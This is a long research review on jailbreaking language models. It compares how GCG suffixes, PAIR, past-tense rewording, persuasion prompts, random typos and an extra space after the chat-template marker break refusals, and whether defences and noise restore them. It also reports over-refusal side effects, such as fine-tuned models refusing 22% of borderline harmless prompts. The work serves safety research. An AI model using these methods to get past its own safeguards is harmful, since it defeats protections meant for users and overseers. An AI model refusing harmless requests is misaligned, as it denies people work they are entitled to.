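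Rewriting can also recover some meaning from a suffix. Ji and colleagues examined Vicuna's paraphrases of 100 prompts with GCG suffixes. The suffix disappeared in 17 of them and became a readable instruction in the other 83, such as a demand for a certain output format or a change of tone. Human evaluators then saw one of Vicuna's answers to an original prompt, along with two paraphrases of the same request with different suffixes. They picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. So at least some of these suffixes have a meaning that affects the model's answers.

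But the suffix's meaning doesn't seem to be enough for the attack to work. Most of the paraphrases contained a readable version of the suffix, yet only 12% of the GCG attacks on Vicuna survived the paraphrasing defence. The exact tokens seem to matter more. When Jain and colleagues tried retokenisation, which splits the same characters into different tokens, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco.

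### One framing, many wordings

Another test of whether exact words matter is to keep the same framing and write new text each time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to twenty times each. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests. It complied with 57% on the first rewording and 88% within twenty, according to a GPT-4 judge.

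The 57% figure is more informative because nobody had searched for wording that worked. The equivalent for a GCG suffix would be writing a new string of gibberish and having it work more than half the time.

Putting a request in the past tense doesn't work on every request. Success on many models started to level off after about ten attempts, whereas if every request had a 57% chance on each attempt, twenty attempts would succeed on practically all of them. Success was lower for harassment and disinformation, perhaps because those requests contain words that make them recognizable in any tense. The future tense worked less well, with a success rate of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the past tense reached 53%.

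Training can close this gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on 50 others. When these refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model also refused 22% of borderline harmless prompts, up from 3%. When they made up 2%, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the borderline prompts. The fix worked on requests outside the training data, so the model had apparently learned something about the past-tense framing, not just particular sentences.

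The earlier table lists this same change to the past tense as a defence, which now looks odd. Rewording a prompt can remove one thing that makes a model comply and add another, so the 22% of GCG attacks that survived the change of tense on Vicuna may have succeeded partly because of the past tense.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, including authority, praise and shared identity. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control of similar length and tone that didn't. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases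 were statistically significant.

The control prompts covered the same substances without any persuasion, and their average compliance ranged from 19% to 57% depending on the scenario around the question. That range is wider than the 16-point effect of persuasion. For the commitment principle, where the model first answers an easier question, the published example of a control is just the bare question, and those controls averaged 47%. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity had higher compliance than their own controls but lower than 47%, so they may have worked no better than asking plainly.

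The experiment is therefore good evidence that framing affects compliance, but weaker evidence that these framings are jailbreaks. Meincke and colleagues also chose substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so small changes could affect how often they complied. They caution that the size of each effect depended on how they worded the principle. They didn't test which persuasive prompts still worked when paraphrased.

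*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) comes a little closer to testing this, though it paraphrased personality descriptions given to a model rather than the jailbreaks themselves. It reports that the paraphrased descriptions had broadly the same effects on the model's resistance to jailbreaks as the originals, provided that the meaning stayed close.

### Has anyone counted the survivors?

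Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of how well suffixes and natural-language jailbreaks survive rewording. Such a study would collect successful examples of both for the same requests, reword them, check that the request was still there, and sample each version repeatedly to see which ones still worked. Two studies from 2026 cover parts of this.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) took 1,440 jailbreak prompts aimed at a small model, ChatGLM3-6B, and replaced words with synonyms for up to twenty rounds. Only 1.4% of the reworded prompts succeeded, compared with 4.9% of the originals. These rates are low because a defence protected the model, and the rewording was meant to make prompts look unlike known jailbreaks, not to keep them effective. Among the prompts that passed the defence's input checks, about 71% of the originals and 42% of the reworded ones worked. That is a substantial drop,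 but much smaller than the drop for suffixes. However, the two groups contain different prompts, and only 48 reworded ones passed those checks.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, found no overall drop in jailbreak success when prompts were altered. They collected 100 natural-language jailbreaks, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, and tested them on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. Average success was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM, which scrambles characters in the prompt, and 16.0% with semantic smoothing. Scrambling raised success from 24% to 38% on Phi-4. On Granite 4.1, success fell from 56% to 49%, which could be chance.

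These totals don't show whether the same prompts succeeded each time. Some of the 24 that worked on Phi-4 may have stopped working while others started. The contrast with PAIR is still striking, and a difference in margin might explain it. The version of PAIR that Nguyen and colleagues ran can stop at its first success, which may leave little margin, while people who share jailbreaks online have no reason to stop there.

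### Selection and lenient judges

The way jailbreaks are shared also makes the public examples unrepresentative. People try many prompts, post the ones that work, and pass on the ones that keep working after others have edited them. Fragile natural-language jailbreaks mostly go unrecorded, so the famous ones will survive rewording better than the average prompt of their kind.

This limits what we can learn from the public prompts about natural-language jailbreaks in general. It matters less for judging how well refusal works, because attackers can also use the prompts that survived. A prompt that survives edits may still fail on a given model. Four of the six models that Pratap and colleagues tested refused all 100 prompts with no defence in place, so nearly all of that study's evidence that prompts survive edits comes from the other two.

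The past-tense results largely avoid the problem, because the rewordings were new and the first attempt counted whether or not it worked. But the researchers chose to write about a framing that worked, and papers rarely cover framings that fail.

Lenient judges are a more serious worry for PAIR. Nguyen and colleagues measured its success rate on three small models at 88–96% with phrase matching but only 8–34% with the StrongREJECT criteria. GCG's rate fell from 34–90% to 18–34%. On Llama 2, PAIR beat GCG under phrase matching (88% to 34%) but did worse under StrongREJECT (8% to 18%).

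Ji and colleagues gave their judge only the model's answer, not the request, so it could count a nasty but useless story as a success. This could inflate the survival rates for PAIR in particular, because a paraphrased piece of fiction is more likely to produce such a story than a request with a broken suffix, which usually gets a refusal.

The measured success of changing a request's tense also depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a success rate of 65% on GPT-4o instead of 88%, and 9% on Llama 3 8B instead of 27%. But natural-language attacks can still succeed often under strict criteria. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, which used the StrongREJECT criteria and allowed five attempts per request, prompts based on persuasion techniques had the highest average success rate of eight attacks, at 52.7%.

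## How easily do small changes break a refusal?

A small change to a refused request usually leaves the refusal in place, but models comply with some requests after a few tries. Language models are sensitive to wording in general, so the fragility of jailbreaks would be unremarkable if random edits turned refusals into compliance as often as they turned compliance into refusals. To test this, researchers need to start with prompts that a model refuses and edit them without searching for edits that work.

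### Rewording refused requests

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, ran this test on two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The starting prompts asked for things such as ransomware notes and keyloggers (programs that record what someone types), and Heverin checked that the model refused each one. Heverin then tested 25 rewordings of each prompt, drawn from five families: giving the model a role, making the request hypothetical, changing how much detail it asked for, adding limits, and asking for concepts instead of procedures. The rewordings didn't depend on the model's earlier answers.

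| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 66 | 65 |
| Reworded prompts | 1,649 | 1,625 |
| Refused | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Partly complied | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Fully complied | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Starting prompts that gave way at least once | 31.8% | 27.7% |

For about three prompts in ten, at least one rewording got past refusal. That is far fewer than the overall failure rate would suggest. If every rewording had the same independent 5.3% chance of getting past GPT-4.1, about 74% of prompts would have done so at least once (1 − 0.947^25). For GPT-4o, at 4.4% per rewording, the share would be about 67%. The real shares are less than half of these, so the failures must be concentrated in certain prompts. GPT-4.1's 87 failures came from 21 prompts, about four each, and the model refused every rewording of the other 45.

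Differences between the rewordings can't explain this. If some phrasings worked better than others on every prompt, the expected share would be even higher than 74%.

The content requested mattered more than the phrasing. Requests for ransomware text succeeded on 24% of rewordings with GPT-4.1 and 16% with GPT-4o. For keylogger code the figures were 9.3% and 6.7%, and for other malware code both models refused every time. The type of rewording had a statistically significant but small effect. Perhaps a threatening note looks more like ordinary writing than a working program does, though Heverin didn't test what caused the difference.

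### Did the rewording do it?

Heverin reports no temperature setting and no repeats of the unchanged prompts, so it is hard to tell how many the model would have complied with without any edits. Larsen's repeated sampling of unedited requests on small open models suggests the number could be substantial. If partial compliance counts as compliance, as it did for Heverin, an average of 17.8% of those requests got both refusals and compliance over twenty tries.

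Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of Larsen's requests changed label across five runs, partly because the judge was inconsistent. For one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 154 requests each produced five identical answers, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those requests.

Some of Heverin's rewordings also change the request. Asking for a high-level description instead of working code is milder, and answering may be right. Heverin counted partial compliance as a failure, including refusals that added some relevant information. Full compliance alone was still about 3.5% on both models, so counting partial compliance doesn't explain most of the failures. Heverin, the study's only author, coded the answers by hand and reports no check by a second person. Both models are also well behind those of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on the current leading commercial models.

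The closest evidence on this question comes from a study of Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026). The study used 647 requests, each written at three levels of bluntness, and sampled eight answers to each version. Gemma complied at least once with 52.6% of the most indirect versions, 11.0% of the middle ones and 1.9% of the bluntest. For 344 requests, Gemma never complied with the bluntest version in eight tries but complied at least once with a less blunt one.

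A softer request might deserve an answer, so the researchers graded each answer against the original request. For 297 of the 344 (86%), two separate graders both found at least one harmful answer. Chance is also a less likely explanation here than in Heverin's study, given the eight samples and the 28-fold difference between the softest and bluntest versions, which chance alone wouldn't produce.

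Phrasing had a much larger effect here than in Heverin's study. This may be because the Gemma rewordings changed how openly a request stated its aim, while Heverin's mostly changed the framing around the request and may have left the most alarming words in place.

Some evidence suggests that individual words matter this much. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced one loaded word in harmless prompts that models had wrongly refused with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed the rate by at most two points, a kind of control that Heverin's study lacks. However, these prompts were all harmless, and refusals may be harder to change when the request really is harmful.

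### Why repeated tries add up

How fast a small chance of a refusal failing adds up over repeated attempts depends on how that chance varies across prompts. The attack success rate is the average, over all prompts, of each prompt's chance of getting through at least once. When prompts differ, this rate rises more slowly than it would if every prompt had the average chance per attempt, because the prompts most likely to get through tend to do so early, leaving mostly those less likely to.

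Heverin's figures for GPT-4.1 show how large the difference can be. They fit a simple mixture in which the model always refuses 68% of prompts and complies with each of the others on one rewording in six. The average success rate per attempt is then 5.3%, but 25 attempts per prompt succeed on only about 32% of prompts, and another thousand would add almost none. Real prompts won't divide this neatly, and some of the 45 that the model refused every time might have succeeded on the thirtieth rewording.

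*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes repeated attempts at one request from attempts that each use a new, randomly chosen request. In the second case, every attempt has the average chance of success, so differences between prompts don't slow the rise in the chance of at least one success. The 74% calculated for GPT-4.1 is therefore roughly the chance of getting at least one answer from 25 random picks among Heverin's reworded prompts. For someone who wants the answer to one particular request, the chance of getting it within 25 rewordings is only about 32% on average.

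Compliance was similarly concentrated among Larsen's unedited requests. Out of 3,504 combinations of request and model, 454 produced full compliance at least once in twenty tries, and the other 87% never did. For the 454, the median expected number of tries to get a compliant answer was only two.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) measured how much the chance of breaking a refusal varies between prompts by adding random noise to harmful prompts for five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Biroli models each prompt's average chance of success as e^(−E), where E roughly follows a bell curve across prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt one standard deviation more resistant than average was about 6.6 times less likely to succeed on a given attempt, compared with about 1.7 times on Qwen 2.5 3B. Only the spread is informative here, because Biroli set the amount of noise separately for each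 model to keep success rare.

The spread also affects forecasts of the attack success rate (ASR). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes earlier work in which −log(ASR) fell as a power law, so each doubling of the number of attempts shrank it by the same factor. Biroli finds that this factor changes as attempts increase, so a forecast based on the first hundred attempts can be wrong by the ten-thousandth.

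### Random typos

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested how well refusals withstand random edits to a prompt. They gave 17 models 450 requests from 45 categories of harm, along with 25 random variants of each request. Some variants had a random string inserted, and others had about 5% of their characters altered. The main tests used a temperature of zero, so that differences between answers came from the edits.

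Altering scattered characters was more effective at breaking refusals than inserting a string, often by a factor of two or more. On Llama 3 8B, inserted strings raised the success rate by an average of 1.8 points and scattered edits by 12.1. Vega and colleagues suspect that scattered edits change how the tokenizer splits the words of the request, so the input still makes sense but doesn't resemble the examples in refusal training. An inserted string leaves most of the original tokens unchanged.

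Random edits had less effect on GPT-4o, which complied with 34.9% of the unedited requests and 44.2% under the most effective kind of edit. The rate for unedited requests is high because some are fairly mild, such as those for medical advice. A system prompt that encouraged safety made the open models comply less often, but random edits still increased compliance.

The most useful control is to send the original request 25 times with the temperature turned up. These are the success rates, in percent, for edits that replace characters at random:

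| Model | Original, one answer, temperature 0 | 25 edited versions, temperature 0 | Original, 25 answers, temperature 1 | 25 edited versions, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1 | 28.7 | 26.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0 | 19.3 | 34.0 | 18.0 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7 | 36.2 | 40.0 | 43.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7 | 68.2 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3 | 59.6 | 87.3 | 67.3 |

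On every model tested except Llama 2, asking the same question 25 times at the higher temperature worked better than asking 25 edited versions at temperature zero. Combining edits with the higher temperature helped the attack a little on two models and hurt it on the other four. An attacker could therefore get much of the effect of typos by repeating the original question.

But this comparison depends on how the researchers counted successes. Their judge sometimes mistook a harmless answer for compliance, so they compared it with human labels and required at least three apparent successes out of 25 for this kind of edit. They required only one for unedited prompts. If one is enough for both, edits at the higher temperature beat plain retries on four of the six models, with 58.7% against 44.9% on Llama 3 8B. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the first holds edited prompts to a stricter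 standard and the second counts more of the judge's mistakes as successes. Random edits probably work better than plain retries on certain models, but by less than the results at temperature zero suggest.

### One character before the answer

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect of a small change. Adding a single space to the end of the chat template raised the share of harmful requests that Vicuna 7B did not refuse from 3% to 100%, in a test of 100 requests. The share rose from 21% to 58% on Mistral 7B and from 0% to 37% on Qwen 2 72B, but stayed at zero on Llama 2 and reached only 3% on Llama 3 8B. A space had no effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-3.5, though other single characters raised their rates to as much as 33% and 58%, respectively.

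Unlike a typo in a request, the extra character comes after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Ordinary chat users can't type there, and the model's answer has to start from that character.

Lin and colleagues trace the effect to pretraining. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it, so a space rarely appears as a token of its own. In 10,000 samples of web text, the token after a lone space was a number at least 96% of the time for five of the six tokenizers they examined. A lone space may therefore make a model more likely to produce a number and start a numbered list, which is a much more natural way to begin instructions than to begin an apology.

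The models' answers partly support this. With the space added, Vicuna began its answers with a number 82% of the time, Mistral 97% and Guanaco 98%, and none of them did so without it. But the original Llama also went from 1% to 92% without starting its answers with a number, so lists can't be the whole explanation.

Llama 2 normally begins its answers with a space, which may be why an extra one does no harm. To test this idea, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instructions, with a space added before each example for one copy. The attack then succeeded 99% of the time on the ordinary copy and 23% on the other, although other punctuation still worked. Such a simple fix suggests that the weakness was a gap in the formats covered by training. (The judge looked for refusal phrases, and a check by hand found it right on 74 of 80 answers.)

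### Does noise break refusals as often as it restores them?

Only a few of these results can be compared with the fragility of jailbreaks. The closest match is on Llama 2 7B, where Robey and colleagues and Vega and colleagues each replaced characters at random. Pratap and colleagues applied one kind of noise to both natural-language jailbreaks that worked and others that the model had refused.

| Starting prompt | Change | Model | Share that flipped |
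|---|---|---|---|
| Working GCG suffix | 10% of characters, one try | Llama 2 7B | 66–94% |
| Refused plain request | 5% of characters, 25 tries | Llama 2 7B | 16–30% |
| Working natural-language jailbreak | 10% of characters, vote over ten copies | Granite 4.1 | at least 13% |
| Refused natural-language jailbreak | 10% of characters, vote over ten copies | Phi-4 | at least 18% |
| Refused natural-language jailbreak | 10% of characters, vote over ten copies | Four other models | 1% |

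These shares come from changes in the total success rates, so flips in opposite directions may partly cancel out. The range for suffixes comes from the limits calculated for SmoothLLM with two copies, and the range for plain requests comes from the two ways of counting successes.

On Llama 2, noise restores refusals far more easily than it breaks them. One scramble stopped at least two-thirds of the working suffixes, while 25 scrambles broke at most 30% of the refusals of plain requests. The test applied twice as much noise to the suffixes, which exaggerates the gap. But the plain requests included milder ones, whose refusals are presumably easier to break, and that should narrow it. Stopping a suffix is also easier because the noise only has to disrupt the attack, whereas breaking a refusal means changing the model's decision while leaving the request readable.

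Natural-language jailbreaks show no such clear pattern. With noise added, Phi-4 complied with at least 14 of the 76 prompts it had refused, and at least 7 of the 56 prompts that had worked on Granite 4.1 stopped working. Pratap and colleagues suggest that noise disturbs the surface features that refusal training relied on, which would matter most for a model already close to complying. They predict that more noise would make such models comply even more often, but they didn't test this. The Phi-4 result could also be due to chance, because it was the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defence, and its p-value of about 0.03 isn't adjusted for the number of combinations. On the four models that had refused every prompt, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, noise broke only 4 of 400 refusals.

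Heverin's rewordings are closer to the paraphrasing tests. Paraphrasing stopped roughly half of PAIR's jailbreaks, while Heverin's rewordings broke about 5% of refusals. The difference is in the same direction as in the Llama 2 figures, but the models and the kinds of rewording differ too much for the ratio between the two rates to be meaningful.

Adding noise directly to the numbers that represent a prompt's tokens can also make a model refuse a jailbreak. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that the researchers could always find noise that did this, but could never find noise that made the model refuse a harmless prompt. So the refusals weren't just a general reaction to damaged input. But because the researchers searched for noise that worked, we can't tell from this result how often random noise would do the same.

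Training can teach a model to refuse in response to damaged input. Vega and colleagues tested a version of the open model Zephyr 7B that its developers had trained to resist GCG suffixes. With 25 random characters appended, attacks succeeded on 26% of harmful requests, compared with 94% for the ordinary version. But the average compliance score on harmless questions with the same kind of suffix also fell, from 0.85 to 0.45, and many of the answers were the exact refusal sentence used in training.

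## Does fragility show that jailbreaks sit in narrow regions?

Fragility alone doesn't show that a jailbreak sits in a narrow region. A suffix that stops working after a small edit may be a lone success surrounded by refusals, or it may lie near the edge of a huge set of working strings.

### Three ways to be fragile

The idea of narrow regions comes from research on image classifiers. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool these classifiers, and researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable yet lie close to almost every image, just as rational numbers lie close to every number even though a number picked at random is almost never rational. If jailbreaks were like this, each working suffix would sit in an isolated pocket, and almost any change to the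 suffix would move it out of that pocket. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that the comparison doesn't explain why a neural network would form such pockets.

A fragile jailbreak could instead lie just inside the edge of a large region of prompts that work, because the search stopped there. Its margin would then be small despite the region's size.

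It is also possible that each token of a suffix adds a push towards compliance, and that the total is barely enough. Suppose that a suffix has twenty tokens and the model complies if their pushes add up to at least 10. Ten strong tokens contribute 0.9 each and ten weak ones contribute 0.15 each, for a total of 10.5. Losing one strong token or four weak ones brings the total below 10 and restores the refusal. If random tokens are swapped for ones that contribute nothing, the suffix still works 50% of the time after one swap, 24% after two, 11% after three and never after four.

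This suffix is very fragile, but it isn't in a narrow region. Any twenty tokens with a total push of at least 10 would work, and there could be an enormous number of these combinations. If the search had continued until each strong token contributed 1.35, the total would be 15, and the suffix would still work after losing any three tokens.

### What random noise should do

Suppose each prompt is a point in a high-dimensional space, and a flat boundary separates the prompts a model refuses from those it answers. Symmetric noise is as likely to move a point in one direction as in the opposite direction. If a prompt is just past the boundary, on the answered side, noise restores the refusal about half the time and moves the prompt further from refusal the other half.

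More generally, if the point lies a distance m past the boundary and the noise has standard deviation σ in each dimension, the chance of a refusal is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This chance is 50% when m is zero and 16% when m equals σ, and it never exceeds 50%, however strong the noise.

Real suffixes fail more often than that. In tests by Robey and colleagues, a single scramble of a tenth of the characters stopped at least 60% of working GCG suffixes on both models. According to the curves Kumarappan and Mehrotra fitted for Llama 2, enough swaps stop about 96% of working suffixes, and a long enough patch stops about 79%. A flat boundary with symmetric noise can't explain these results.

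If the region where a jailbreak works is curved, noise could push a prompt out of it even from well inside. Llama 2 7B represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, and adding noise with standard deviation σ to each number moves the point by about 64σ (σ times the square root of 4,096). If the region were a ball with a radius of 30σ, the noise would almost always move a point out of it, even from the centre.

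Even with a flat boundary, noise that systematically removes the suffix's push toward compliance would also explain the results. GCG picks each token from tens of thousands because it helps the attack, so a random replacement will usually help less. Random swaps therefore tend to move the prompt back toward refusal, rather than equally in all directions as symmetric noise would.

The shape of the decline doesn't show which explanation is right. The measured curves fall gradually. A pocket with a sharp edge should make a suffix fail suddenly, but the average over many suffixes would still fall gradually if each failed after a different number of edits. The invented suffix's survival rates of 50%, 24% and 11% would also fit an exponential curve fairly well.

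### Rare and narrow are different

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, allows about 10^90 different twenty-token suffixes. Each has about 640,000 neighbours one token away (20 positions times 31,999 replacements). Working suffixes are globally rare if they make up a tiny share of the 10^90, and locally narrow if few of their neighbours also work.

If one in 10^30 suffixes worked and these 10^60 working suffixes were scattered at random, almost none would have a working neighbour. If instead 1% of each working suffix's neighbours also worked, a random one-token change would break a suffix 99% of the time, but each suffix would still have 6,400 working neighbours, and each of those would have thousands of its own. The working suffixes could then form one vast connected region, even though they are rare and fragile.

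GCG's success is evidence against working suffixes being scattered at random. A standard run makes about 256,000 queries, which gives it no realistic chance of finding a one-in-10^30 string by luck. Either working suffixes are much more common than that, or the loss falls as the search approaches one. Working suffixes could still sit in small regions, as long as the loss falls toward those regions.

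Other results also suggest that working suffixes are not isolated. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) notes that GCG selects a single suffix from many candidates and so overlooks other weaknesses. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), most of 1,200 suffixes also worked on some requests other than the one each was made for.

The share of suffixes that work is hard to measure. If it is much smaller than one in n, a random sample of n suffixes will usually contain none that work, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a result can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. One way around this is to break a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one input in ten reaches a certain score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on for nine levels, the probability of passing all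 nine is 10^−9. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this idea to estimate the probability that a model will produce a particular token, down to about 10^−9. The probability of a whole harmful answer is harder to estimate, and the estimate would show only how rare working suffixes are, not whether they cluster.

### Why errors in noise imply errors nearby

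For image classifiers, there is good evidence that many adversarial examples lie at the edge of a large region. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked whether errors so close to ordinary images are surprising, given how often classifiers fail on images with random noise.

With a flat boundary, the error rate in noise determines the distance to the nearest error. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, the boundary must be at a distance

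d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, d is 2.33σ. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 64σ from the original image, so the nearest error is about 27 times closer than a typical noisy copy. The same boundary can therefore leave a classifier right after 99% of large random changes but wrong after a tiny change in the worst direction.

Ford and colleagues tested this formula on classifiers for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, the nearest error they could find was about as far away as the formula predicts. In one ImageNet example, the classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the original image, and a search found one at 0.189, while a typical noisy copy was 31.4 away. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. In a two-dimensional slice through the space of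 images, the poodle errors found by noise and by search lay in the same connected region, whose edge looked nearly flat.

They found one exception, a classifier of handwritten digits that its developers had trained to resist small perturbations. It resisted them better than an ordinary classifier but was no better at handling random noise, so the flat-boundary formula doesn't hold for every network.

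A related theorem holds for a boundary of any shape. If a share μ of noisy copies are errors, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No other shape puts errors farther away than a flat boundary does. However, the theorem applies only to the noisy copies, not to the original image.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, had already tested the pocket idea more directly. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers and added random noise to them. Removing the wrong label from every image took much stronger noise than the distortion that had fooled the classifier. A flat boundary would produce this result, because random noise in so many dimensions has only a tiny component pointing back towards the original image. But the correctly classified originals were far more stable than the adversarial images. On ImageNet,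 the noisy copies of a given image either nearly all kept their label or nearly all changed it. A single flat boundary can't explain the images whose copies nearly all changed, so some adversarial regions must be smaller or more curved.

The reason for the broad regions is less certain. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) found adversarial examples in continuous stretches rather than small pockets, and attributed this to networks behaving almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the network it examined was less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones, which contradicts that explanation but not the finding that the stretches are continuous.

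### Where the comparison with text weakens

An image can change by an arbitrarily small amount, but a prompt can't change by less than one token, and a single token can change the meaning completely. There is a version of the noise theorem for strings, but it is much weaker for short ones. According to a result used in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018), if a share μ of random strings of n tokens succeed, then the share of all strings within b replacements of a success is at least

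1 − e^(−b²/n) / μ

Suppose 1% of random twenty-token suffixes worked. The theorem would then guarantee only that half of all suffixes are within 11 replacements of a working one, and 11 tokens is more than half the suffix. For strings of 2,000 tokens, the distance would be 103 replacements, or about 5% of the string. If only one twenty-token suffix in 10^30 worked, the theorem would guarantee nothing useful. It also assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't true of ordinary text. So the fact that random typos break some refusals doesn't imply that a much smaller edit would have been enough.

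The comparison with images works better inside the model, where each token becomes a vector that can change gradually. In *Gradient Cuff*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2024) added random noise to these vectors and found that the share of answers that weren't refusals changed more steeply around jailbreak prompts than around ordinary questions. They built a defence that rejects prompts where this change is steep, which cut the average success rate of six attacks on Vicuna from 76.7% to 25.7%. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) shows the same contrast between 100 GCG prompts and 100 ordinary ones. The ordinary prompts almost never got a refusal, even with noise.

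A steep slope suggests that a jailbreak is close to refusal, which is true in all three pictures. In a pocket, nearly all directions would lead to refusal, but at the edge of a large region only some would. The slope estimate can't reliably distinguish the two cases, because it combines the changes from a limited number of random directions, and a drop along all of them can also produce a large value.

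### Features or accidents?

Fragile inputs can still work for systematic reasons. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers rely on patterns that help identify objects, even though people can't see these patterns and small changes to an image can reverse them.

They define a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature is non-robust if those changes bring the average to zero or below.

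To show that classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image very slightly so that a classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then trained a new classifier on the altered images with those wrong labels. To a person, the training set would look mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. When the wrong labels were random, the new classifier got 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. When every class had its own fixed wrong label, so that the visible content pointed to the wrong answer, it got 43.7%. The tiny alterations must have contained real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other kinds of adversarial example exist, including some built by Nakkiran that don't teach a new classifier anything useful.

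In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether adversarial suffixes are features in this sense. They contrast this with the view, which they attribute to Cherepanova and Zou, that suffixes work because they are so unlike the training data that the model's alignment fails. If being unlike the training data were enough to make a suffix work, its effect on the style of harmless answers shouldn't matter.

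Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 harmless prompts and prepared two sets of answers, one written as poems and the other as structured points. For each set, they optimised a suffix that made a model answer in that style, and then attached it to 520 harmful requests. These are the results for suffixes made of real tokens:

| Model | Suffix | Harmless answers in the intended style | Attack success rate |
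|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Poem | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Structured points | 86.8% | 67.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Poem | 74.2% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Structured points | 88.6% | 88.3% |

On Llama 2, both suffixes controlled the style of harmless answers equally well, but only the one for structured points worked as a jailbreak. This result is hard to explain if any sufficiently strange string can defeat refusal. It fits Lin and colleagues' earlier finding that a stray space can make a model start a numbered list instead of refusing. Both suffixes worked on Mistral, whose refusals are weaker, so comparing them there is less informative.

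Fine-tuning gave a similar contrast without any suffix. GPT-4o complied with none of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, 4.9% after training on the poems, and 72.7% after training on the structured answers. This suggests that the answer's format can compete with refusal, but it doesn't show how suffixes work, because fine-tuning changes the model itself.

The evidence that ordinary jailbreak suffixes contain features is weaker. Zhao and colleagues also optimised suffixes on harmful answers and looked for consistent effects on harmless prompts. One suffix produced bullet points in about 78% of harmless answers and succeeded on 77.8% of harmful requests to Llama 2. But they found these effects by reading the answers, and they acknowledge that other suffixes had no recognisable effect. They also studied only features that people can recognise, whereas the most surprising image result concerned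 features that people can't see.

If a suffix works by making the model write a list, other strings that have the same effect should often work too, so the suffix would belong to a large set of working strings. Each string could still be fragile, because one edit might remove the effect.

### Telling the pictures apart

The three pictures lead to different predictions for several experiments.

| Experiment | Isolated pocket | Edge of a large region | Sum of small pushes |
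|---|---|---|---|
| Add symmetric noise to the token vectors | Almost all copies restore refusal | At most about half do | At most about half do |
| Replace tokens at random | Almost all replacements restore refusal | About half do, if the changes are symmetric | Most do, once the lost push exceeds what the suffix can spare |
| Keep searching after the first success | The suffix stays fragile | It survives more edits | It survives more edits |
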